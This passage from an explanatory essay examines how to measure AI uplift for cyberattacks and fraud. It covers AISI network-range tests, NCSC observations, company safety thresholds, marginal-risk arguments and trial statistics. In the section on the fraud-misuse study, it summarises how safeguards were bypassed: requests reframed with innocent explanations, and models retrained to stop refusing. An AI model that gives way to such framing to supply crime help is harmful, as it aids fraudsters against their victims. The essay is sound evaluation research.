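Cost might matter more than the success rate, since skilled people with enough time would probably get in eventually. If a team charged $30,000 and succeeded half the time (both figures are invented), each success would cost $60,000 on average, about 360 times GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168. But the $168 covers only the use of the model, and an ordinary customer can't buy the same attack from OpenAI at that price. Thesis9 reports that the company released the model with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards or settle for a weaker model without them.

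Some human comparisons exist for smaller tasks. In a test AISI reported in April 2026, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a difficult problem that required working out how an unfamiliar program works. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) puts the cost at $1.73. According to Digital Today, a human expert could need about 12 hours, which would make the model roughly 70 times as fast. This is only one task, and it was presumably singled out because the model did so well on it.

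AISI also calculates time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take human experts. AISI calls them inexact predictors because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. A long time horizon therefore can't substitute for a human attempt at Zero Energy.

Existing automated tools would be a cheaper baseline. Attackers have long had programs that look for known weaknesses and try standard attacks without AI. Such a program would presumably have failed on Zero Energy, since the designers had left no deliberate weakness and the two successful models ran experiments and built their own tools. The uplift might then be close to 100 percentage points for an attacker who can only start a program and wait. That figure would be far too high for a skilled attacker, who would adapt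 the tools to the network as KoreLogic's analysts adapted their rules to the passwords.

Evaluators more often publish comparisons with earlier models. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test two generations of models on 226 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

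Such figures are good evidence of how fast models are improving, but they measure uplift only for an attacker who already has the older model and might switch to the newer one. For many criminals, the relevant older model is an open one they can download. AISI found that open models had moved closer to the leading ones than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind, but it could not predict whether they would match the jumps made since. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the best open model would measure what the new model adds for these criminals. That gap would shrink as open models improved, even though the danger had grown.

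Comparisons between models also depend on the prompts, software and time the models are given. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap additional software then closed the gap. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, so its score of zero may partly reflect the test set-up.

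### Whether AI helps people attack

As Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although it thought a person steering them could improve the results. In computer security, published trials with people are much rarer than tests of models alone.

Meta described a test with a non-AI arm in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Sixty-two staff volunteers, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, attempted one simulated attack with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Everyone worked without AI first, so practice should have helped them in the second round, and the lack of improvement is a little more convincing as a result. But an unexpectedly hard second challenge could have hidden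 a gain. The model is also more than two years old and far weaker than those that solved Zero Energy, so the result is a poor guide to present systems.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026) examined models' answers rather than people's success. The team asked fourteen models for help with romance scams, the impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. Each conversation consisted of twelve prepared questions that followed the crime from planning to expansion. GPT-4.1 scored 20,088 answers on two six-level scales developed with police and policy experts. The actionability scale measures whether an answer contains material a criminal could use, and the information access scale measures whether it goes beyond what a web search would provide.

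| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (a refusal, or generic information) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provided "relatively minimal uplift" unless someone went to great lengths to bypass their safeguards. "Uplift" is too strong a word for this evidence, because nobody in the study searched the web for the same information. Instead, experts estimated what a search would find, and the team built that estimate into the scale. Level 2 means information equivalent to basic search results, and level 3 means information organised more efficiently than manual research would organise it.

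By that estimate, 32.5% of the answers were better than a basic search, which is less reassuring than the 88.5% for actionability. If practised fraudsters can find and organise information as well as a level 3 answer does, only 7.5% of the answers would improve on what they could produce themselves. Testing a group of people with a search engine could have shown which figure is closer to the truth. Mai and colleagues list the missing search comparison as a limitation and ask for comparisons with human performance in future work.

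The AI arm was also weak. Refusals count as low scores, so the 88.5% partly reflects how well the safeguards worked. Two of the fourteen models were "uncensored" versions, which developers had retrained to stop refusing. These two scored 4 or more for actionability on 22.5% of their answers, four times the overall share. One has only 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer. A criminal would choose whichever model answered best, so an average over all fourteen is a poor measure of the help they could get.

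The team also tried only simple ways around the safeguards. Asking for the same information with an innocent explanation raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points. Mai and colleagues expect more sophisticated attempts to get further, and say their conclusion applies to low-effort use.

A trial with people would be easier to score in computer security than in biology. Volunteers could attack a simulated network with or without a model, and the software running the network would record whether they succeeded, so nobody would have to judge how dangerous a written plan was.

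### What the British agency observed

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software originally made for security testing with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. They had become faster and more persistent, and could attack on a larger scale for less money. But the NCSC, whose post was titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, said that they were exploiting only known weaknesses and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker could not do before.

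A week later, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This statement is compatible with the November post, because AISI had tested some of the most capable models with their safeguards off, while the attackers in the post often used cheap models and ready-made software. Tests like AISI's can show what will be possible once such capability spreads, whereas observing attackers shows what they have done with the tools they have.

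The November finding uses the recent past as its baseline. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise might be coming. Even then, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not seen exploitation increase in step with the number of weaknesses being found. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise to September. Incidents often take time to come to light, which may explain why the rise was not reported earlier.

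A comparison over time has no control group, so other causes, such as victims getting better at noticing signs of AI, could account for part of the rise. The number of AI-assisted attacks can also rise while the total stays the same, if criminals who would have attacked anyway start using AI. The agency's remarks about speed, scale and cost suggest that more has happened than existing attackers switching to AI, but they don't separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed during the autumn.

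### Why cheaper attacks count as uplift

It would be easy to read "nothing new" as "no uplift". But with AI, the same money may pay for many more attempts:

expected successes = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × chance of success per attempt

The table gives an invented example of someone with $10,000 to spend on attacking companies.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1,000 | $50 |
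| Chance of success per attempt | 10% | 5% |
| Attempts for $10,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Expected successes | 1 | 10 |

With AI, the attacker breaks into about ten companies instead of one on the same budget, without using any new technique. A test that compared single attempts would show the attacker doing worse with AI, because each attempt is half as likely to work.

The attacker could also spend the savings on persistence against one target. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

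1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a defender who notices the first may block the rest, and an attack that fails for a basic reason will keep failing. The true figure would usually be lower, but repeated attempts still help the attacker when they take almost no money or effort.

This reasoning does not excuse the 2019 PassGAN paper, in which the network made about 20 times as many guesses as Hashcat's Best64 rules. A guess costs far less with Hashcat than with PassGAN, so Hashcat would have made more guesses on an equal budget. In attacks on networks, by contrast, AI costs less than a person working by hand, so it could make more attempts on the same budget.

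Long before language models, criminals used conventional programs to send scam messages by the million and scan the internet for known weaknesses, so the baseline for volume has to include those programs. AI probably adds the most to attacks that used to need a person's attention at several points, and the least to those that were already fully automatic.

The agency's annual review anticipated this kind of change. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Mai and colleagues also cite earlier research that criticised evaluators for focusing on what models can do and neglecting how much they reduce costs. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can do something new would miss most of what the NCSC described.

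### Unpublished weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

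Cryptography has an unusually clear non-AI baseline, which is the best published attack. Researchers measure an attack by the number of operations it needs, so the gain is

gain = operations for the best published attack ÷ operations for the new attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best published attack on some algorithm needs 2<sup>128</sup> operations and a model finds one that needs 2<sup>100</sup>. The new attack needs about 270 million times fewer operations, but it is still useless because a computer doing 197 billion operations a second, the rate at which the graphics card in the PassGAN example tested MD5 guesses, would take about 200 billion years to run it. Reducing 2<sup>70</sup> operations to 2<sup>60</sup> is only a thousandfold gain, yet it would cut the same computer's time from about 190 years to 68 days. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing the starting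 point as well as the size of the gain.

For now, outside researchers can't calculate how much these discoveries improve on published attacks, because they don't know which algorithms are affected or how much work the new attacks take. Keeping this secret is reasonable, since publishing the details could help attackers. With Zero Energy, by contrast, AISI has published the AI's result, but nobody has measured the human one.

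The best published attack is also the right baseline only for some actors. Criminals mostly have to rely on published attacks, while an intelligence agency may have found better ones and kept them secret. Still, experts study widely used algorithms for years, so if AI finds a weakness they all missed, that is good evidence that it added something, whatever the weakness's practical value.

### Does PassGAN's record justify doubt about present systems?

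The reports of December 2026, with their alarming headlines about a new kind of AI, may remind some readers of PassGAN, and they do share its lack of a proper baseline. AISI's test can't support a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra outperforms human attackers. Such a claim would need the same scrutiny as the claim that PassGAN outperformed Hashcat.

The comparison with password cracking is limited because the non-AI alternatives differ. PassGAN did worse than a free program that anyone could download and run in minutes. No comparable free program is known to break into a network like Zero Energy when given only a goal. The alternative there is a team of skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. Even if such a team succeeded every time, a model that did the same for $168 would be a large gain for an attacker who couldn't hire one, provided the attacker could use the model without safeguards.

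PassGAN is also weak evidence about AI in general. It was a small, single-purpose network, and its faults, such as repeating most of its guesses, came from its design. FLA, another neural password guesser, published in 2016, beat well-configured conventional tools in several tests, so PassGAN's faults are not grounds for dismissing even neural password guessers as a group. The AI systems of 2026 have much less in common with PassGAN than FLA does.

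Recent events count against using PassGAN's history to predict slow progress, since that prediction would have been badly wrong within months. Until April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. By December, two had finished a much harder range the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year.

PassGAN's history helps in deciding which claims to check. Most of its reported advantage over other password guessers disappeared once the number of guesses and the settings were checked. The same kind of check rules out the comparison between five hours and five months, but all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs still count.

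## Choosing the non-AI baseline

A new password guesser can beat Hashcat with the Best64 rules by a wide margin and still lose to a professional with private rules. Both comparisons can be accurate because they use different non-AI baselines. The range of baselines is wider in biology and computer security, where the alternative to AI may be anything from a search engine to a hired specialist. An evaluator has to decide which of these to compare AI against, and that choice can determine whether a study finds any uplift.

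### What the evaluator has to decide

Most of the other choices depend on the actor, the person or group whose chances the evaluator wants to know. The evaluator should specify the actor's skill, money and time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. One of its thresholds concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. A model could help one of these groups a lot and the other hardly at all. In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, the estimated gain was larger for experts than for students.

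The baseline should include whatever tools such an actor could realistically get, including published work by experts and combinations of tools. A trial's rules can prevent this, as when Hong and colleagues ruled out courses and outside advice.

Who sets up the tools also matters. A team that has spent a year building a neural network knows the network far better than the programs it competes with, and has more reason to improve it. Paying outsiders to run the baseline, as Ur and colleagues did when they hired KoreLogic, avoids this problem.

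The AI method and the non-AI baseline need the same data and the same amount of whatever limits the attacker. That limit is usually guesses for passwords with a slow hash, hours for passwords with a fast one, and money for work that needs skilled labour. PassGAN (2019) used the same training passwords for both methods but not the same number of guesses.

Researchers need to set up the AI as carefully as the baseline. Otherwise, they may repeat the problem in the study by Rehman and colleagues, who tested small language models without any password training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, addresses this by having evaluators try to get as much from the model as the attacker in question could. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. They treat the result as a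 lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model.

OpenAI is less demanding about the non-AI baseline than about the model. Its main biology threshold compares the model's help with "unlimited access" to older tools, but people with unlimited access to Hashcat may still run it with Best64. An evaluator who followed both instructions literally would compare a carefully prepared model with whatever people managed without it, and would tend to overestimate uplift. A safety team may prefer overestimating uplift to underestimating it, but readers should know about the bias.

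### Three baselines

Where money allows, an evaluator should measure three baselines.

| Baseline | Guessing passwords | Harmless laboratory tasks | Breaking into a test network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | Hashcat with a small rule set it ships with | A novice with a search engine and no guidance | A standard scanning program, started and left alone |
| Typical competent use | Large public rule sets and several programs combined | A novice with a good reading list and a basic course | A working penetration tester with the usual software |
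| Expert use | A professional who writes rules for the target | An experienced laboratory scientist | A specialist team with time to build its own tools |

Non-AI baselines differed widely in the 2015 password study. John the Ripper cracked just under 3% of the Complex passwords with its stock rules and 29% with published contest rules added, while KoreLogic's professionals cracked 44%. A hypothetical new neural guesser that cracked 35% would be 32 percentage points ahead of the default configuration, 6 ahead of a competent user who added the contest rules, and 9 behind the professionals.

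Anyone could get 26 of the 32 points by downloading better rules, so reporting only the first figure would make the tool look like a breakthrough. Reporting only the last could obscure the tool's benefit to most users. The three real scores also come from runs of different lengths, so a study would have to equalise the number of guesses before comparing them.

The default configuration is the least informative of the three, but it is worth including because it takes almost no effort to run, anyone can repeat it, and it allows comparison with older papers. Some attackers also use default settings.

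Typical competent use requires the most judgement, because someone has to decide what is typical. The evaluator could ask several practitioners what they would run, then publish the list before testing the AI. An evaluator who can run only one baseline should choose this one, matched to the actor, because it is usually closest to the best non-AI means the actor could really use.

A baseline that uses experts costs the most, and its results depend on which experts take part. That uncertainty is acceptable if the evaluator reports how many experts there were and how much time they had.

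### Is an expert baseline fair to a novice?

One objection is that an expert baseline is unrealistic because a novice can't do what an expert does. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI and 40% with it, and that experts without AI also succeed 40% of the time. Subtracting the experts' score from that of the novices with AI gives an uplift of zero. Yet AI has made novices eight times as likely to succeed, and there are far more novices than experts.

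The objection is right about that subtraction. A company or government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should compare novices who have the model with similar novices who don't. In the example, the uplift is 35 points, and an expert's score should not reduce it.

The expert score helps explain where those 35 points come from. Experts can reach a 40% success rate with the old tools, so the novices' low score reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a limit of the tools. The next step is to test how much of that knowledge is easy to teach. If novices with an expert's reading list and a week of training reached 30% without AI, a good course could supply 25 of the 35 points. Restricting the model would then keep those 25 points from novices only until someone offered them the course. Such cases may exist, as suggested by the virology task on which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone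 the key paper and AI brought no benefit.

Expert methods also spread to novices. KoreLogic's analysts wrote the password-cracking rules from the 2010 contest, and any beginner can now download them. An expert baseline therefore gives a rough idea of what novices may manage later without AI, at least where the expert's skill can be written down. Manual laboratory skill is harder to write down, so it spreads more slowly.

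A more serious objection is that extra baselines require more participants. The laboratory trial had 153 participants in two groups and could still have missed a moderate benefit. Splitting the same people into four groups would leave about 38 in each. To limit the number of extra participants, researchers could keep two large groups for the main comparison and ask a few experts to attempt the same tasks with the old tools. This would show roughly what those tools can do without making the main result less precise.

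### What the companies compare with

AI companies' own thresholds differ in both the actor and the baseline. The table lists several from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Threshold | Actor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help with known biological or chemical threats | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated in the threshold |
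| Anthropic: help with novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: faster AI research | OpenAI's own researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: "Critical" cyber capability | The model itself | Nothing |

OpenAI's 2021 date predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Anthropic's 2023 date puts GPT-4 in the baseline, so a comparison with that baseline measures what newer AI adds to older AI. In biology the two dates may give similar results, since trials in early 2024 found no significant benefit from 2023 models, though those trials were small. The results could differ more in computer security, where GPT-4 could already write working code.

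OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the 2021 comparison. For the tier below, however, OpenAI compares the model with public information or search engines and gives no date. Search engines now often answer with AI, so the two neighbouring tiers may have different baselines. The wording may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an August 2026 statement about slowing its own training runs, says the company will revise the Preparedness Framework.

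Meta and Google DeepMind also define thresholds by what a model would help people do. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the thresholds for weapons depend on "the level of uplift a model provides towards realizing a threat scenario". The measured uplift depends on the baseline Meta's evaluators choose. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, two of the framework's levels cover models that could enable actors with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, one for "significant" harm and the other for "severe" harm.

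OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has no non-AI comparison, but the company makes one earlier, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. It tracks a risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale, with the same kind of actor or for the same cost using existing tools and no advanced AI. OpenAI again gives tools available in 2021 as an example. The company therefore judges the non-AI alternative once for a whole category instead of measuring it for each model. That seems reasonable for a program that breaks into hardened networks by itself, since no conventional tool is known to do so.

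Comparing a model alone with a non-AI tool works less well when people and models work together. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, criticised the company's lower "High" cyber threshold because its emphasis on automation could miss a large boost to human attackers. Comparing attackers with and without the model would detect that boost.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Companies often compare a new model with its predecessor, which can hide a large total change. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time without AI, and each new model adds 3 percentage points. The developer strengthens its safeguards only if a model adds at least 5 points over its predecessor. After ten models, novices succeed 40% of the time, but no model has met that threshold. The second model would have met it if the developer had compared each model with the original 10%. Comparing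 each model with a rival's has the same effect if two companies take turns moving slightly ahead.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 warned about this kind of accumulation, and a fixed date in the threshold is one way to prevent it. But a fixed date is hard to reproduce in a trial with people, because participants can't be given the internet of 2021 the way a researcher can run a 2021 copy of Hashcat with 2021 rules. Control groups use today's internet with AI blocked, so they can still find videos, articles and AI-written pages that did not exist in 2021.

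A baseline fixed at a past date also leaves out later improvements in conventional tools. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper or published rule sets have improved since 2021, a comparison with that year counts the improvement as uplift from AI. A better baseline for most trials would exclude AI but include the latest version of everything else. The evaluator would still have to decide what counts as AI, which is hard when some of Hashcat's rules were generated by machine learning.

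A comparison with the past can also understate uplift. If attackers gain from AI while defenders improve equally fast, the number of successful attacks stays the same as last year, even though attackers would have done worse without AI.

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it defined a threshold for AI that automates AI research. In July 2026, it clarified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, so the past pace is a sensible baseline. The past pace would be a poor baseline for misuse, where the aim is to find out how much the AI helps.

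A comparison with the previous model is still worth publishing. It shows what one release changes, and it is often the only comparison a company can make in the few weeks before a launch. Readers also need a fixed or AI-free baseline to see the total uplift.

### The marginal-risk argument

The choice between fixed and moving baselines is central to the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should assess these models by their marginal risk. An analyst would first describe a specific threat, then establish how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked. The analyst would then assess how much risk open models added and how hard that added risk would be to defend against.

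If a model only repeats what a web search would find, restricting it protects almost nobody. It also gives up the benefits of open models, which outside researchers can study closely and smaller organisations can adapt. For some threats, other defences may work better than restricting the model. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

The argument is weaker when the comparison is with other AI models. Suppose two companies each offer a model that raises novices' chance of success from 10% to 40%. If either company withdraws its model, novices can use the other, so each company can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is zero. If risk is measured this way, neither company is responsible for the 30 percentage points that the two models have jointly added.

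The term "marginal risk" does not specify the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues use it for a comparison with existing technologies, which may include web search as well as other models. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. A reader could mistake this for a comparison with web search.

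Anthropic still has a serious reason to consider its rivals. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do.

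Anthropic has set conditions on its use of marginal risk analysis. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its contribution to the total is small. If it believes the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk analysis, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report.

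OpenAI allows itself to change its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition makes it harder for companies to undercut each other in turn, but safeguards could still fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

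For a decision about one release, the relevant baseline is everything else an attacker can use, including existing AI. Measuring how much danger AI has added in total requires a baseline without AI. Open models make this second measurement especially important because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded the weights, so they permanently become part of the baseline for the next release.

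### Weak baselines in other fields

Weak baselines also appear outside password research. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Fairly simple older methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

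In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed attempts to solve fluid equations faster with machine learning. Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. For example, a baseline is weak if a fast, approximate network is compared with a slow, highly precise solver that could have run faster at lower precision. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, which is the same remedy as giving password-cracking methods an equal number of guesses.

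*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten was a poor choice of baseline. In one of the paper's own tests, a simple statistical method detected an infection in network traffic better than a group of neural networks.

These counts measure different things, so they can't be combined into a general rate of weak baselines. The fluid-equation review counts unfair comparisons, and some of the methods in them might have won fair ones. The recommender study is stronger evidence against the methods themselves because it reran them against tuned competitors. FLA shows that a neural method can also pass such a test.

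Researchers probably choose weak baselines because they know their own method best and because journals and conferences favour new methods that win. In misuse evaluation, incentives may bias estimates of uplift in either direction, since a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low estimate and a firm that sells protection benefits from a high one. Choosing the baseline before seeing the AI's results would limit both biases.

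### Tools that guess and systems that replace skill

Password-cracking methods are easy to compare because they all produce a list of guesses. A language model may instead help with planning, searching, writing code and correcting mistakes. No single conventional tool does all of that, so the non-AI alternative is usually a mixture of software, reading and skilled people.

Testing one step at a time can be misleading. In an invented example, a task has three independent steps, and a novice without AI succeeds at the first 90% of the time, the second 90% and the third 10%. The novice completes the whole task about 8% of the time. A model that raised only the third step to 60% would raise the whole task to about 49%, but a trial of the first two steps would find no benefit, however good its baseline was. A trial can also find a large benefit where the whole task barely improves, as when a model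 greatly improves the paperwork but almost everyone still fails at the laboratory bench.

Even a strong baseline for every step may not be enough, because somebody has to connect the steps. An attacker without AI has to notice that a step has failed, work out why and decide what to try next. Much of a professional's value comes from that judgement, as KoreLogic's analysts showed when they wrote new rules in the middle of an attack. An evaluator who measured only separate tools would miss this judgement, both for attackers with AI and for those without it.

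The baseline may therefore have to be a person the attacker could hire. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The specialist may refuse or report the team to the police, so the baseline has to account for willingness as well as salary. Password research never had to consider willingness because an attacker can simply download a rule set.

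## Calculating and reporting marginal uplift

Even after an evaluator has chosen the baselines, the same results can support opposite headlines. Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 people of similar skill to four groups. Everyone can search the web and has eight hours to complete a harmless task that stands in for a harmful one.

| Group | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search only | 20 |
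| Tuned non-AI tools | 45 |
| AI without the tuned tools | 40 |
| AI with the tuned tools | 55 |

From the same table, a firm selling protection against AI misuse could accurately report that AI doubles people's success rate, and the AI's developer could accurately report that people do slightly better with conventional tools.

### What each measure hides

The simplest measure is the difference in success rates. The AI's 40% success rate is 20 percentage points higher than search's 20% and 5 points lower than the tuned tools' 45%. The 5-point loss matters only to someone who would replace the tools with the AI.

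Adding AI to the tuned tools produces a larger gain, raising the success rate from 45% to 55%. The marginal uplift is 10 points for people who can get and use the tools, and 20 points for people who can only search.

Dividing the rates instead gives a ratio of 2 (40 ÷ 20) for AI compared with search. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure of uplift because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. They also recommend testing the model alone to find out whether people contributed anything or only passed on the model's answers.

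| Measure | Example from the trial | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | AI against search: +20 points | The starting point, since going from 1% to 21% gives the same figure |
| Ratio of success rates | AI against search: 2 | How many people succeed, since going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 gives the same figure |
| Combined gain | AI added to tuned tools: +10 points | Whether another conventional tool would have added as much |
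| Time or cost to reach the same result | Depends on records kept during the trial | People who never reach the result |

A comparison of completion times has to account for participants who never finish. Suppose the 40 people who succeeded with AI took three hours on average, and the 45 who succeeded with the tuned tools took five. The difference is two hours, but it leaves out the 60 people who failed with AI and the 55 who failed with the tools. Counting everyone who failed as having used all eight hours gives averages of 6 hours with AI and 6.65 with the tools, a saving of about 40 minutes. Hong and colleagues used a method of this kind in their laboratory trial to estimate that participants with AI finished one task six days sooner.

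Combined gain also depends on when people start using the AI. In a study for Amazon with 527 non-experts, Gupta and colleagues measured the AI's effect on writing a plan from scratch separately from its effect on improving an existing plan. In at least one subject area, the two effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions, so averaging them would have hidden both.

For their second measure, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, but no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement may therefore have come partly from the extra day's work. Asking the control group to revise its plans too would have separated the two causes.

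### Ratios when the baseline is near zero

If 1 of 100 people succeeds without AI and 5 of 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 4 percentage points. "Five times as likely" sounds far more alarming than "four more people in a hundred". The ratio is also very unstable, because one more success in the control group would halve it to 2.5 and one fewer would make it infinite.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, and they think such cases deserve the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but zero successes in a small control group don't establish this. If people without AI had a true success rate of 26%, a control group of ten would still have no successes about one time in twenty. Even if none of 100 people succeeded, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

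A high baseline limits the ratio, as it did in Anthropic's 2025 trial. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, but no model can reach it once the baseline exceeds 20%. A company that used this threshold could unintentionally make it impossible to reach by strengthening its baseline.

Readers can also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates. In the computer-based biology study, for example, the odds ratio for AI compared with search is 2.67. Reporting every group's success rate solves most of these problems, because readers can then calculate any measure they need. It also helps them notice the shifting baselines described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

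### Calculating the interval

A different 400 people would have produced somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true effect, calculated so that about 95 in 100 repeated trials would produce a range containing it. The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from trial to trial:

standard error = √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) ÷ n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ÷ n<sub>2</sub>)

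Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates, and n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of people. For AI against search, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 12 points, on either side of the 20-point difference.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
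| AI against search | +20 points | 8 to 32 |
| AI against tuned tools | −5 points | −19 to +9 |
| AI with tuned tools against tuned tools alone | +10 points | −4 to +24 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, so AI almost certainly helps people who would otherwise just search. The trial does not show whether AI is better or worse than the tuned tools, or whether adding AI to them improves results.

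The ratio needs an interval too. For AI against search, it runs from about 1.3 to 3.2, so a reported doubling of success is consistent with anything from about a 30% increase to slightly more than a tripling. The simple formula for differences works well with 100 people and success rates near the middle of the range, but statisticians use other methods when there are very few successes.

### How many people a trial needs

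Power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant effect if there really is one of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)) ÷ d<sup>2</sup>

people, where d is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 45% to 55%, this is 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or roughly 390 people per group. The invented trial had 100, which gave it only about a 30% chance of detecting a true 10-point gain.

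Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A trial against a weak baseline is therefore much cheaper. Detecting the 20-point gain over search takes about 80 people per group, a fifth as many as detecting the 10-point gain over people with good tools. A team with a limited budget is more likely to get a significant result if it chooses the weak baseline, even though that comparison is less informative.

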